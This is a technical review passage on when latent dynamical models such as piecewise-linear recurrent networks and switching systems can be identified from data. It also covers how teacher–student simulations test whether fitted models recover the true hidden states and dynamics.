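For thresholded readouts, *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li, 2023) gives a weaker condition, which allows several states to share an output as long as such outputs make up a negligible part of all possible outputs. A thresholded readout meets this condition if the columns of B are linearly independent. An output with all units active then comes from exactly one state, and outputs with a silent unit lie on the zero-volume boundary of the set of possible outputs.

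In return, the transition rule has to be analytic, so that its values in any small region determine it everywhere. Data from times when all units are active then also determine the rule for silent units. Softplus, a smooth version of the threshold-linear function, is analytic, but the threshold-linear function itself is not, since its values above the threshold do not determine where it bends. A softplus network with a thresholded readout is therefore identifiable up to an affine change if the observation noise is known. Neither theorem establishes whether the PLRNN itself is identifiable.

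### Switching systems

Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li designed their theorem for switching systems, in which a discrete regime selects the transition rule at each step. With K regimes, a sequence of T steps is a mixture of Kᵀ components, one for each possible sequence of regimes. The mixture can be decomposed in only one way, apart from the order of its components, if the component densities are linearly independent. Analytic rules make this independence possible because two different analytic rules can agree only on a set of zero volume, whereas two different threshold-linear rules could agree on half the state space.

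For a piecewise-linear G that meets the weaker condition, the data determine the transition rules up to the order of the regimes and an affine change of the hidden state. The theorem makes no assumption about how regimes follow one another. In simulations with two hidden variables, three regimes and 2 to 100 outputs, the estimated regimes had an F₁ score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of at least 0.996. On videos of a moving ball the score was 0.988, but the error in the transition rules was 0.309, compared with at most 0.031 in the other simulations.

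In *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies*, Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues (2026) extend the result to rules that depend on several earlier steps, even when the number of regimes is unknown. With several lags, one state appears in the transition probabilities of many later steps, which makes linear independence harder to prove. They therefore group time steps into blocks so that each block depends only on the one before. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) uses the same grouping for a wider class of noise distributions.

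Regimes with different noise variances can also rule out the rotations. Suppose two hidden variables have uncorrelated process noise, with variances of 1 and 1 in the first regime and 1 and 4 in the second. A 45-degree rotation leaves the first covariance matrix unchanged, but the second then has diagonal entries of 2.5 and off-diagonal entries of 1.5 or −1.5. An analyst who requires uncorrelated noise in both regimes can therefore rule out this rotation. If the variances in the second regime were 4 and 4, this requirement would not rule it out.

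*End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the next regime depend on the hidden state and allows any invertible observation map, with the observation noise as one of its inputs. This more general model needs stricter assumptions about the dynamics. In some region of the state space, every regime must be more likely to continue than to end. The regimes must also be distinguishable, meaning that for each one, some history makes it more than 50 per cent probable, and these histories all end in the same state. Regimes that last longer need not be as easy to tell apart. With some further conditions on the noise and the transition rules, the hidden states are identifiable up to an affine change. The remaining ambiguity is reduced to reordering, scaling and a shift if, for every pair of hidden variables, there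 are two regimes between which the ratio of noise levels differs from one variable to the other.

A PLRNN also switches between linear rules, but this theorem does not apply to it because its current state alone determines the next rule. At any given state, only one regime can continue.

The invertible observation map also simplifies EM. The algorithm calculates the hidden states directly from the data, so the E-step only infers the regimes, which it can do exactly. Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues tested the method on videos of a ball bouncing in a box, with one regime for each of four directions. When the model predicted future frames, its F₁ score for the regimes was 0.932. A version in which the switches did not depend on the hidden state scored 0.362, because it could not predict collisions with the walls.

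### Noise that varies or is not Gaussian

Independent, non-Gaussian noise can reveal the axes without any regimes. If two variables have independent, uniformly distributed noise, their joint values fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, and the two coordinates are no longer independent.

Gaussian noise can also help if its distribution changes. *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each hidden variable has its own noise source. The noise distribution depends either on a known label, such as the weather around a drone, or on the previous noise value, as with gusts of wind. For K hidden variables, the label or previous noise must take at least 2K values that change the noise distributions in sufficiently different ways.

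Under these conditions, the data determine both the states and the transition rule up to reordering and a separate warp of each variable. Each fitted variable therefore corresponds to one true variable, although its scale may be stretched unevenly. Affine results instead allow variables to be mixed but not warped. In experiments, the relevant labels are often unknown. *Meta-iLaD* (Ye, Piya and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a few example sequences recorded under the same conditions, from which a neural network infers what distinguishes those conditions.

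| Source of information | Main conditions | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant Gaussian process noise | Smooth, injective G | Affine |
| Switching rules | Piecewise-linear G, analytic rules | Affine |
| State-dependent switching | Invertible G, persistent and distinguishable regimes | Affine |
| Noise variances that differ between regimes | One of the two switching results, different variance ratios | Reordering, scaling, shift |
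| Noise that varies with a label or its past | Injective G, separate noise for each variable | Reordering, separate warps |

### Clamping a hidden variable

An experimenter who can perturb the system does not need the noise to vary. Nejatbakhsh and Wang (2025), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models*, proposed a model in which a stimulus sets some hidden variables directly. They proved that it is identifiable for linear dynamics and piecewise-linear observation maps. They then applied it to simulations of motor cortex, recordings from mice during light stimulation and recordings from macaques during electrical stimulation. In both sets of recordings it outperformed a standard state-space model. Tolle and colleagues extended the theory to nonlinear dynamics, with the transition

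z_{t+1} = m_t ⊙ F(z_t) + C s_t + ε_t

Here s_t is the stimulus, C determines which hidden variables it reaches, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. The mask m_t is 0 for each variable that receives input and 1 for the rest. This clamps each stimulated variable, so its next value is the input plus noise, regardless of the previous state. An ordinary input would be added to F(z_t), so the variable would still depend on the previous state.

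The two units from the linear example, which keep 0.9 and 0.5 of their states, show why this reveals the axes. If we clamp the first unit at zero, the state (1, 2) moves to (0, 1) and the state (1, 4) moves to (0, 2). A 45-degree rotation turns these results into (−0.71, 0.71) and (−1.41, 1.41). Both new coordinates still depend on the previous state, so the stimulus clamps neither of them.

For the general argument, let D be a diagonal matrix with 0 for clamped variables and 1 for the others, and let D′ be the same matrix for a second, equivalent model. Without stimulation, the two models' predictions are related by F′(Vz + c) = V F(z) + constant. With stimulation, they are related by D′F′(Vz + c) = V D F(z) + constant. Combining these and differentiating gives D′VJ = VDJ, where J is the Jacobian of F. Since J is invertible for at least one state, D′V = VD, or entry by entry

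Vᵢⱼ (Dⱼⱼ − D′ᵢᵢ) = 0

A variable clamped in one model therefore cannot include any contribution from an unclamped variable in the other. If, for every pair of hidden variables, some stimulus clamps exactly one of them, then V can only reorder and scale the variables, although they may still differ between the models by a shift.

The experimenter does not need to stimulate each variable separately or know in advance which ones a stimulus reaches. Three stimuli would be enough for five hidden variables if the first clamped variables 1 and 2, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 and 4. Each variable would then have a different pattern of responses to the three stimuli.

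EM could use such data with a small change. When a PLRNN unit is clamped, its next state contains no information about its incoming weights, so the M-step would leave that transition out of the unit's regression. Tolle and colleagues instead use variational inference with neural networks.

Inputs that do not clamp anything can also help, but the known results need other restrictions. Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Identifiable Representation and Model Learning for Latent Dynamic Systems*, identify the hidden states of certain noiseless systems up to scaling. The dynamics must be linear, or nonlinear with an input that enters linearly, and the analyst must write them in a standard form in which the input reaches the variables one after another. This form fixes the coordinates by convention, so the result does not show which variables the original system used.

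### Tests on simulated oscillators

Tolle and colleagues first tested their method on the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a neuron. In this model, a fast voltage v and a slow recovery variable w follow

dv/dt = v − v³/3 − w + 0.5

12.5 dw/dt = v + 0.7 − 0.8w

The system settles into a repeating cycle. A random linear map and a tanh function converted the two variables into four outputs, with no observation noise added. The training data were 200 trials of 50 seconds each, with stimuli at random times, about one every five seconds. Tolle and colleagues fitted models with linear and nonlinear transition rules from ten random starts each. They then ran the models on 100 new trials with stimuli up to 20 per cent stronger than those in training.

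To measure latent accuracy, each model was run forward from an initial state and its hidden variables were correlated with the true ones, after allowing for reordering, scaling and shifts. The nonlinear models had an average correlation of 0.97 and reproduced the cycle. The linear models produced a spiral instead, because a linear rule cannot generate a cycle that attracts nearby states. Model selection correctly chose two hidden variables from a range of one to four.

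On the Van der Pol oscillator, whose cycle has a different shape, latent accuracy was 0.93 for the nonlinear models and 0.55 for the linear ones. Rollout accuracy, which compares the predicted outputs instead, was 0.94 and 0.58, respectively.

The FitzHugh–Nagumo result depended on setting small entries of C to exactly zero during training. Without this step, latent accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.74. If every entry is even slightly different from zero, the model treats every stimulus as clamping every variable, so the stimuli no longer distinguish the variables.

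### Three models of a decision

The three decision models mentioned earlier, which can produce the same trajectories, are a harder case. Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023), in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, use them to illustrate how difficult it is to infer recurrent dynamics from partial recordings. In the simulations of Tolle and colleagues, each model has two hidden variables:

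- In the point attractor, the variables decay towards zero at rates of 0.5 and 1 per second.
- In the line attractor, one direction does not decay at all and the other decays at about 1.2 per second.
- In the bistable well, the first variable follows dz₁/dt = −0.6z₁³ + 2z₁ + 0.1. It has stable values near −1.80 and 1.85 and an unstable value near −0.05 between them.

An unknown input can hide these differences. With the right input, the point attractor can follow any path that the bistable system takes on its own. A sudden push, however, affects the three systems differently. Its effect fades in the point attractor and partly persists in the line attractor. In the bistable system, the effect fades unless the push carries the state past the unstable value, which changes the decision.

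Tolle and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear models on 40 trials of 20 seconds from each system, with ten outputs and frequent stimuli on two channels. The linear models recovered the point and line attractors but merged the bistable system's two wells into a single fixed point. The nonlinear models recovered all three mechanisms and had significantly higher latent accuracy than the linear models on the bistable system.

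These were favourable conditions, with no observation noise and the correct number of hidden variables. The published flow fields, which show where each fitted model moves from each state, also come from the best of ten random starts. Tolle and colleagues chose that start by comparing the fitted Jacobians with the true ones, which would be impossible with a real brain.

### How many interventions, and of what kind

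In the bistable system, latent accuracy rose from near chance with no stimuli in the training data to near its maximum with about 600 stimuli. The near-chance score exaggerates how hard it is to recover the dynamics without stimuli, because every test trial included stimulation and a model trained without stimuli could not have learned their effects. The further improvement as training stimuli became more frequent is better evidence that more interventions help.

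With the number of pulses held about constant, varying their strength improved latent accuracy by 1.86 standard deviations, and varying their timing improved it by 0.71. Pulses of a single strength at regular intervals gave the worst results. This makes sense because identical pulses tend to push the state into the same places, so the data contain little information about the rest of the state space. The same trends appeared in the point and line attractors. Rollout accuracy closely followed latent accuracy in these tests, while reconstruction accuracy stayed high even when the hidden states were wrong.

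### Soft interventions

The theorem requires hard interventions, in which a stimulated variable loses all dependence on its past, though there can be noise around the clamped value. Tolle and colleagues tested softer interventions by letting the stimulated variable keep part of its natural next value. In the bistable system, latent accuracy was 0.98 with a complete clamp, declined gradually as the clamp weakened, and was poor when the stimulus was added to the natural dynamics. A standard state-space model and a more flexible one never recovered the states as well, even with the type of stimulus that suited them best.

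Electrical stimulation may be far from a complete clamp. Tolle and colleagues suggest that silencing neurons with light, or controlling a cell electronically with a dynamic clamp, would come closer. But even complete control of a neuron does not necessarily clamp a hidden variable. In a low-rank network, each hidden variable depends on many units, so silencing one unit removes only a small part of the variable's dependence on its past. To clamp the variable, a stimulus would have to control the whole pattern of activity that carries it.

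### Stimulation of macaque and human brains

The macaque data came from 96 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of one monkey. They included 685 trials with stimulation at one of 12 sites and 686 without. Tolle and colleagues fitted models with 12 hidden variables to the spike counts. The nonlinear models reconstructed both kinds of trial better than the linear models did. In rollouts, their advantage was largest on stimulation trials, so nonlinearity seems to matter most for predicting how the brain responds to stimulation. The nonlinear models also gave better rollouts than the linear ones with 5, 15 or 20 hidden variables.

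The human data came from one epilepsy patient with electrodes inside the brain. After cleaning, the data contained 99 recording channels and 423 single pulses at 50 sites. Tolle and colleagues used 25 hidden variables and held out all ten pulses at one site. To predict the response there, they used a small neural network that took the position of the electrodes and estimated the stimulus's effect on the hidden variables. Rollout accuracy at the held-out site was 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one. On new trials from the other sites, the two models reconstructed the data equally well, but the nonlinear model again gave better rollouts.

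These results show that the nonlinear model predicts responses better, but not that it recovered the brain's true hidden variables, which nobody can observe. In the fitted human model, the stimuli separated only about 44 per cent of the pairs of hidden variables, so the model did not meet the condition for identifying each variable. The figure for the macaque model was 93 per cent. Both figures come from the fitted matrix C and would be wrong if C were wrong.

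The prediction for the held-out site also goes beyond the theory, which constrains the effects only of stimuli in the data. The site was 3.5 millimetres from the nearest one used in training, so the test required only a short interpolation. In a pilot analysis, Tolle and colleagues simulated stimulation at 77 pairs of contacts, 33 of which had never been stimulated. The nonlinear model predicted larger and longer responses at the 26 pairs in tissue that doctors had linked to seizures than at the others, while the linear model did not. This fits the clinical expectation that such tissue is overexcitable, but many of the sites were far from any real stimulation and there was only one patient.

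The same limit applies to the hidden states. In theory, Gaussian noise eventually carries the system everywhere, so the theorems determine the transition rule across the whole state space. A finite recording covers only part of it, and the theorems do not establish how much data would be enough. If the bistable system never reached the second well during a recording, a fitted model could match all the data and still have only one stable state.

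## Recovery tests on simulated networks with known answers

The identifiability theorems do not establish whether an algorithm finds the right answer from a recording of realistic length. Researchers check this with teacher–student tests. They simulate a known network (the teacher), fit a second network (the student) to its noisy outputs, and compare the two.

### States and parameters one at a time

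Durstewitz tested his EM algorithm for PLRNNs in stages, starting with state estimation alone. The first test used a three-unit network that repeats a pattern every 15 time steps. Unit 1 receives an input at step 1 of each cycle and unit 2 at step 10. Fifty cycles with process noise gave 750 time points, and a random 3-by-3 matrix B turned the above-threshold activity into three noisy outputs. Given the true parameters and random starting states, the algorithm closely recovered the true states. Only six of the 2,250 state values (about 0.27 per cent) ended up on the wrong side of their thresholds.

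The five-unit memory network gave similar results. With the true parameters and five outputs over 800 time steps, the estimated states followed the true ones closely on both kinds of trial. Fewer than 2.3 per cent of the estimated states were on the wrong side of the threshold.

These conditions made inference fairly easy. If a network has as many outputs as units and B is invertible, a single noise-free measurement reveals the activity of every unit above its threshold. When there is little noise, the algorithm needs the transition rule mainly to estimate the units below threshold.

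Durstewitz then supplied the true states and estimated the parameters. The algorithm calculated the covariances around those states and ran one M-step. For both networks, it closely recovered the starting means, A, W, B and the two noise covariances.

The remaining errors could have come from the M-step's allowance for uncertainty about the states or from the limited amount of data. The allowance is a mistake when the states are exactly right, though a small one when there is little noise. As for the data, if a unit keeps half of its state at each step and only process noise moves it, the standard error of its entry in A after 760 transitions is about √(0.75/760), or 0.03. The error is smaller if cues move the unit much further than the noise does. Tests with strong cues and weak noise therefore favour the M-step as well.

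### States and parameters together

The full test on the memory network used 20 outputs instead of five. Durstewitz ran EM from 240 random sets of parameters, with the process noise variance fixed at 0.01. For the five runs with the highest likelihood, the observations calculated from the inferred states matched the data almost perfectly.

In the best run, all five estimated units were linearly related to the true ones. Most of the slopes differed from 1, as expected when the model doesn't fix each unit's scale. In the best solutions, the correlations between the estimated and true values of A and W were above 0.78.

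Some of the shortfall in W may come from these differences in scale, since rescaling the units also changes the weights between them. The correlation between the rescaled and original weights can then be below 1 even though the two networks are equivalent. Durstewitz reordered the units before calculating the correlations, but this does not correct their scale. Rescaling the units does not change the entries of the diagonal matrix A, so any differences in A are real errors.

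Durstewitz also compared the parameter errors before and after EM for all 240 runs. EM clearly reduced the errors and left them centred near zero, so he describes the estimates as relatively unbiased. This centring is weak evidence of accuracy because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. If the true weights were balanced around zero, a student with every weight set to zero would also have errors centred on zero. The estimates of the starting means are less precise than the others because each depends on a single state.

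The cues partly fixed the order of the units, so reordering them after the fit improved the parameter estimates only slightly. Researchers recording from a brain area usually don't know which hidden variable an input reaches, so they would not have this help.

### Alignment before scoring

To match estimated units to true ones, Durstewitz used Procrustes analysis, which finds the rotation that brings two sets of points closest together. Let Z and Ẑ contain the true and estimated states, with one row per unit and one column per time step. If the singular value decomposition of ZẐᵀ is USVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ minimises the squared difference between Z and RẐ. R may include a reflection as well as a rotation.

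Another option is to regress the true states on the estimated ones, which allows any linear map between them. In the preprint of the same work, Durstewitz expected that a successful fit would usually recover the true states up to such a map, even when no estimated unit corresponded to a single true unit.

The choice of alignment can change the score a lot. Suppose two true units vary independently with equal variance, and the student has the same states with the axes rotated by 45 degrees. Each estimated unit then has an absolute correlation of only 0.71 with each true unit. After alignment by Procrustes analysis or regression, the correlation between matching units is 1.

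For a linear model, 1 is the fair score because the data can't determine the axes. For a PLRNN, the thresholds prevent units from mixing, so the rotation would be a real error and either method would hide it. A PLRNN's units can still be rescaled separately without affecting the data, and a rotation can't correct for this. An alignment should allow exactly the changes that don't affect the data, which for a PLRNN are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number.

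Regression can also make a poor fit look better than it is. If the estimated states were pure noise, regressing a true state on 14 of them over 1,000 independent time points would still explain about 1.4 per cent of its variance. But neighbouring time points are usually similar, so 1,000 recorded points may be equivalent to only 50 independent ones, in which case the figure would be about 29 per cent. Fitting the map on one part of the data and scoring it on another avoids this problem.

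### A linear student

Durstewitz also fitted a linear model to the outputs of the memory network, replacing max(0, z − θ) with z − θ and leaving the number of parameters and the estimation procedure unchanged. When he calculated the observations from the states inferred at the same time step, both models had similar errors, close to zero. When he ran the models forward by one or more steps, the linear model's error rose sharply while the PLRNN's stayed low. Some increase was inevitable even for the PLRNN because future process noise is unpredictable.

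The linear model initially succeeds because the 20 outputs are a linear function of the five units' above-threshold activity. A linear model can use these five activities as its hidden states and reproduce every output, whatever its transition rule. But if all five activities vary independently, they take up all five hidden states, leaving none to track how far a unit is below threshold.

A unit's current activity is not always enough to predict its next activity. Suppose a unit keeps 0.9 of its state at each step and is about to receive an input of 1. If its state is −2, the next state is −0.8 and the unit remains silent. If its state is −0.1, the next state is 0.91 and the unit becomes active. Its activity before the input is zero in both cases, so a linear model that has stored only the activity makes the same prediction for both.

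Durstewitz warns that a linear model may not fit even the current observations if the teacher is strongly nonlinear. The memory network has only one stable fixed point, so its nonlinearity is fairly mild.

### Chaotic and oscillating teachers

A PLRNN student has a harder task when the teacher is not a PLRNN. Koppe and colleagues used the Lorenz system,

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

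whose path traces two loops shaped like a butterfly's wings and never exactly repeats. These equations contain products of variables, while a PLRNN contains only linear pieces. There are no true weights to compare with the student's, so the test has to compare behaviour.

Comparing the two time series point by point does not work well for a chaotic system. The largest Lyapunov exponent here is about 0.9, so a small difference between two paths grows about 2.5-fold per unit of time. An initial error of 0.001 would reach 1 after about eight time units even if the student had exactly the right equations. In an example from Koppe and colleagues, a student that reproduced the butterfly had a mean squared error of 2.48, while another that settled into a simple repeating cycle had a lower error of 1.4.

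Koppe and colleagues measured how often the teacher and the student visit each part of the state space and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The student generated its path without further data. By visual inspection, students with a normalised divergence below about 0.4 reproduced the butterfly well, and the researchers counted these as successes.

They ran the same kind of test on the van der Pol oscillator, which has two variables and settles into a repeating cycle. Each system supplied 100 series of 1,000 time steps, with process noise variances of 0.3 for Lorenz and 0.1 for van der Pol. The success rates with staged training were:

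| Hidden units in the student | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 15% | 24% | 35% | 28% |
| Van der Pol | 20% | 31% | 25% | 35% |

With 100 series per network size, each percentage has a standard error of about four or five points. The fall from 35 to 28 per cent for Lorenz could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 15 to 35 per cent probably isn't. In a wider search, about 16 units worked best for Lorenz and about 14 for van der Pol.

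Fits to a single short series could therefore succeed, but they failed more often. Koppe and colleagues point out that some other methods needed hundreds of hidden units and millions of samples for these systems, whereas eight units and 1,000 time steps could be enough for a PLRNN. However, only 15 per cent of the Lorenz fits succeeded at that size. These rates date from 2019, and PLRNNs can probably achieve higher ones. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) ranks PLRNNs among the state-of-the-art models for reconstructing dynamics.

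About half of all van der Pol fits, including some counted as unsuccessful, produced a stable cycle, although its frequency and amplitude were often wrong. A low divergence did not guarantee the right frequency, since two systems can visit the same states at different speeds. For Lorenz, the divergence was only weakly correlated with the error in the Lyapunov exponent (0.27). The success rates therefore depend somewhat on the measure and the cutoff.

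Koppe and colleagues also trained linear students with the same staged procedure, but none reproduced the Lorenz attractor. On van der Pol data, they at best produced oscillations that decayed to a fixed point.

With a real recording, the true system's distribution is unknown, so the student's distribution can't be compared with it. Koppe and colleagues suggest instead comparing two distributions of the student's own hidden states, one inferred from the data and the other generated in a free run. On the Lorenz system, the divergence between these two correlated with the divergence from the true system (0.72 on a logarithmic scale). A large divergence between them is therefore a useful warning sign, but this check could still miss some failures.

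### Low-rank teachers

Pals and colleagues tested students with the same structure as their teachers. They trained a rank-2 teacher network of 20 units to oscillate with a period of 50 time steps, then simulated trials of 75 steps with variances of 0.04 for the process noise and 0.01 for the observation noise. The student also had 20 units and rank 2, and it received one noisy output from each of the teacher's units.

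After training with variational sequential Monte Carlo, the student reproduced both the cycle and the amount of noise. Pals and colleagues checked this by running the teacher and the student freely for 10,000 steps and comparing their autocorrelations, which measure how similar a signal is to itself at different delays. The peaks give the oscillation's period, and their decline shows how quickly noise disrupts the rhythm. A student without process noise might have the right period, but its rhythm would be far too regular.

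They repeated the test with spike counts from a 40-unit teacher. The student again recovered the cycle, and its mean firing rates and intervals between spikes matched the teacher's. Because the link between a unit's activity and its firing rate included an unknown scale and offset, the student's dynamics could be stretched or shifted relative to the teacher's.

Another teacher, with 60 units, was trained to remember an angle. After 25 time steps, it received the sine and cosine of one of eight angles for 25 steps, then had to output both values for the next 100. The trained network had 17 fixed points and approximated a ring attractor, a ring of states that would each persist unchanged. A student that received the same stimuli recovered the approximate ring. A rank-1 teacher classified the average of a fluctuating input as positive or negative, and its student's dynamics also matched the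 teacher's.

To compare the student's hidden variables with the teacher's, Pals and colleagues changed the coordinates so that the columns of M, the first factor of the weight matrix, were perpendicular and had length one. They then chose the signs that made student and teacher agree. This alignment is fair because the coordinates of a low-rank network's hidden variables are arbitrary.

### The process noise level

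For the PLRNN tests, Durstewitz fixed the process noise before running EM, because the units have no fixed scale and the size of the noise is therefore arbitrary. In the low-rank tests with Gaussian outputs, each output is the activity of a known unit plus noise. This sets the scale, so the process noise has a true value to compare with the student's estimate.

Pals and colleagues repeated the oscillation test with three levels of process noise. For each teacher, they trained five students at each of several particle counts. When the proposal used the current measurement, the estimated noise was close to the true value with enough particles, but not with too few. The estimates were also less reliable when 64 particles moved according to the transition rule alone, as in the bootstrap filter.

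The choice of proposal matters at the noise levels of the original oscillation test. The columns of M are perpendicular and have length one, so the 20 outputs together measure each of the two hidden variables with an error variance of 0.01. The process noise variance is 0.04, so bootstrap particles spread out with twice the standard deviation of the measurement error. If all 64 particles start from the same state and the measurement falls at a typical distance from the prediction, the weights are so uneven that the sample is worth only about nine equally weighted particles.

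A proposal that uses the measurement places the particles 80 per cent of the way from the prediction to the measurement, with a variance of 0.008. Particles that start from the same state then all receive the same weight.

Uneven weights also distort the estimated parameters. The training objective is the expected logarithm of a noisy likelihood estimate, and it falls further below the true log-likelihood when the estimate varies more. Training therefore favors parameters that make the estimate less variable, even if they fit the data less well. Using more particles reduces this bias. An incorrect noise level may come from the algorithm rather than the data.

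### Noise, length, outputs and dimension

Differences between the studies make it hard to isolate the effect of any one condition:

| Test | Teacher's hidden variables | Student's hidden variables | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durstewitz, memory | 5 | 5 | 20 | 40 trials of 20 steps |
| Koppe and colleagues, Lorenz | 3 | 8–14 | 3 | One series of 1,000 steps |
| Pals and colleagues, oscillation | 2 | 2 | 20 | 200 trials of 75 steps per training pass |

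Noise variances can't be compared directly because the systems have different scales. Only Pals and colleagues varied the process noise systematically, and they used a method designed to estimate it. Durstewitz describes his two examples as having relatively low noise, so they provide little evidence about noisy recordings with many states near their thresholds, where his Gaussian approximation is least accurate.

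Other kinds of data can partly make up for noise. Kramer and colleagues fitted PLRNNs to simulated systems that produced both continuous and categorical data. When one type was missing or too noisy, their algorithms could use the other to reconstruct the dynamics. This could help in experiments that record an animal's choices together with its brain activity, provided both depend on the same hidden states.

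The best evidence on sequence length comes from Kramer and colleagues' comparison, in which EM outperformed variational inference at 1,000 time steps but not at 2,500. For linear systems, in theory, quadrupling the data halves the error in the system matrices, but there is no such rule for the PLRNN. The low-rank students had far more data than the others. Each pass of the oscillation test used 15,000 time steps, so its success doesn't show that the method would work with 800.

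Durstewitz's own tests also differed in the number of outputs: he used five when the true parameters were known and 20 when they had to be estimated. If the additional outputs have similar weights and independent noise, having four times as many halves the error in estimating the units' activity from a single measurement. The full test was therefore easier in this respect than the test with known parameters, although B had 100 entries to estimate instead of the 25 it would have had with five outputs.

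Each of these tests gave the student at least as many outputs as the teacher had hidden variables. An observer who sees only units 3 and 4 of the memory network has fewer outputs than hidden variables, which makes recovery harder. For linear systems, the amount of data needed grows very quickly with the ratio of hidden variables to outputs, so good results with 20 outputs may not carry over to two.

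The tests also show little about what happens when the student has the wrong number of hidden variables. Durstewitz gave the student the correct number of units, and Pals and colleagues gave it the correct rank. The Lorenz students had more hidden units than the teacher had variables, but a PLRNN needs extra linear pieces to approximate a smooth curved rule, so this was not necessarily a mistake. In the intervention study by Tolle and colleagues, model selection found the correct dimension for a simulated neuron, but that student also had data from stimulation.

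### Teachers that differ from their students

A student with the same form as its teacher can, in principle, match it exactly, so success shows that the algorithm can find the right parameters within the right family of models. A brain doesn't belong to any of these families. The Lorenz results suggest how much performance can fall when the teacher has different equations, but the comparison is rough because a chaotic attractor is also harder to learn than the memory network's single fixed point.

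Durstewitz gave the student several other advantages. The cues, the units they entered and their input weights were all known. The algorithm kept the thresholds fixed, so it did not have to learn where each unit switches on. The full EM test used only one teacher, a stable network that he had chosen because it solved the memory task reasonably well. The 240 runs therefore show how the result depends on the starting parameters, but not how it would vary between networks.

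The choice of teacher is a particular problem for questions about memory because the memory network has only one stable fixed point. The test therefore can't measure how often EM would find several stable states if they existed. The five-unit network with three stable states that Durstewitz describes would be a natural teacher. Without such a test, a fitted model with one stable state is weak evidence that the recorded system has only one.

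The van der Pol test gives a rough detection rate. Every series came from a system with a stable cycle, but only about half of the fitted models had one. The opposite error also occurs, where the student has a stable cycle and the teacher has none. Koppe and colleagues show one student that settled into a simple cycle even though its teacher, the Lorenz system, is chaotic.

Most of these teachers also had fixed weights, whereas an animal may learn during a recording. Thurm developed a PLRNN whose parameters change over time and tested it on benchmark systems and on recurrent networks trained on artificial rule-learning tasks. The fitted model showed how those networks learned. However, it was trained on their hidden states, so this test did not require inferring the states from noisy outputs. Tests with the toolkit by Versteeg and colleagues would require this, because the student receives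 only simulated spikes.

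## Good fits with wrong dynamics

In a simulation, researchers can compare both the hidden states and the outputs of a fitted model with the true ones. Matching hidden states is stronger evidence of correct dynamics than matching outputs, but a model can match both and still have the wrong dynamics.

### Accurate states with inaccurate rates of change

A clear example comes from a single simulated nerve cell. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the standard equations for such a cell in 1952. The current through the cell's membrane depends on the voltage V and on three hidden variables, n, m and h. Physiologists call these variables gates because they determine how easily sodium and potassium ions pass through the membrane. Each gate moves towards a level that depends on the voltage. For m, the rule is

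dm/dt = (m∞(V) − m) / τₘ(V)

where m∞ is that level and τₘ is the time constant.

In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) trained models on simulated currents and voltages and used the gates only after training. Each model inferred its hidden state from 15 milliseconds of data and predicted the next 20. Zang and colleagues then fitted a cubic function, which they call a chart, to estimate the gates from the model's hidden state and the voltage. By the chain rule, the same chart converts the model's own dynamics into predicted rates of change for the gates.

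In the main test, the experimenter holds the voltage at one level after another. The scores are R², the share of variance an estimate explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

| Hidden variables in the model | m, from voltage alone | m, from hidden state alone | m, from both | Rate of change of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
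| 3 | 0.976 | 0.650 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.826 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.922 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

The estimates of m were almost perfect, but the estimates of its rate of change at the same time points were poor. The test can detect the right dynamics. When Zang and colleagues replaced the model's hidden state with transformed versions of the true gates, the score for the rate of change was 0.995 after a linear transformation and 0.970 after a nonlinear one.

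Other architectures had the same problem. The best predictor, a sequence model called S4D, scored 0.993 for m but 0.406 for its rate of change. Rate scores were higher for the slower gates, at about 0.90 for n and 0.74 for h in the three-variable model.

Another test, which used no derivatives, started from the gates estimated at one moment and compared each model's next step with the exact one. Every model scored at least 0.998 for the next value of m, but at most 0.34 for the change in m. Because m usually changes very little in one step, even a model that predicts no change gets the next value almost right.

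### How a flexible alignment creates agreement

The voltage alone gives a score of 0.976 because m follows it quickly. Suppose the voltage switches every 10 milliseconds between two levels, at which m settles at 0.1 and 0.9 with a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds. An analyst who estimates m from the voltage alone is wrong only for the first few tenths of a millisecond after each switch, and gets an R² of 0.98. But this estimate is constant between switches, so its rate of change is zero even just after a switch, when the true rate is 8 per millisecond, and the R² for the rate of change is 0.

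The fitted charts estimated m partly from the voltage. When Zang and colleagues changed only the voltage and kept the model's hidden state fixed, the estimate of m typically jumped by more than 0.2, whereas the true gate typically changed by 0.027 in one step. The voltage alone gave a score of 0.976 for m, which makes a score of 0.99 much less impressive. The hidden states did contain information about m, since adding them removed 67 to 77 per cent of the error left by the voltage. In one training run, a model with a single hidden variable averaged 0.937 across the three gates, because the gates are correlated with the voltage and with each other.

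Reporting how well the alignment works without the model's hidden states is a better precaution against this problem than scoring the chart on new recordings. Scoring on new recordings exposes overfitting, but the relationship between m and the voltage holds in those recordings too.

Small errors in a fast variable can also cause large errors in its rate of change. If a gate has a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in its estimated value changes the rate given by the Hodgkin–Huxley rule by 0.1 per millisecond. With a time constant of 5 milliseconds, the change would be only 0.002. The total error in the rate also includes any difference between the model's rate and the true rule's rate at the estimated state. These two errors can cancel or add up, so models with almost identical state scores can have very different dynamics.

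If the estimated gates equalled the true ones at every moment, their rates of change would be equal too. But an R² of 0.99 still allows errors during brief periods, and most of a fast variable's change happens in those periods.

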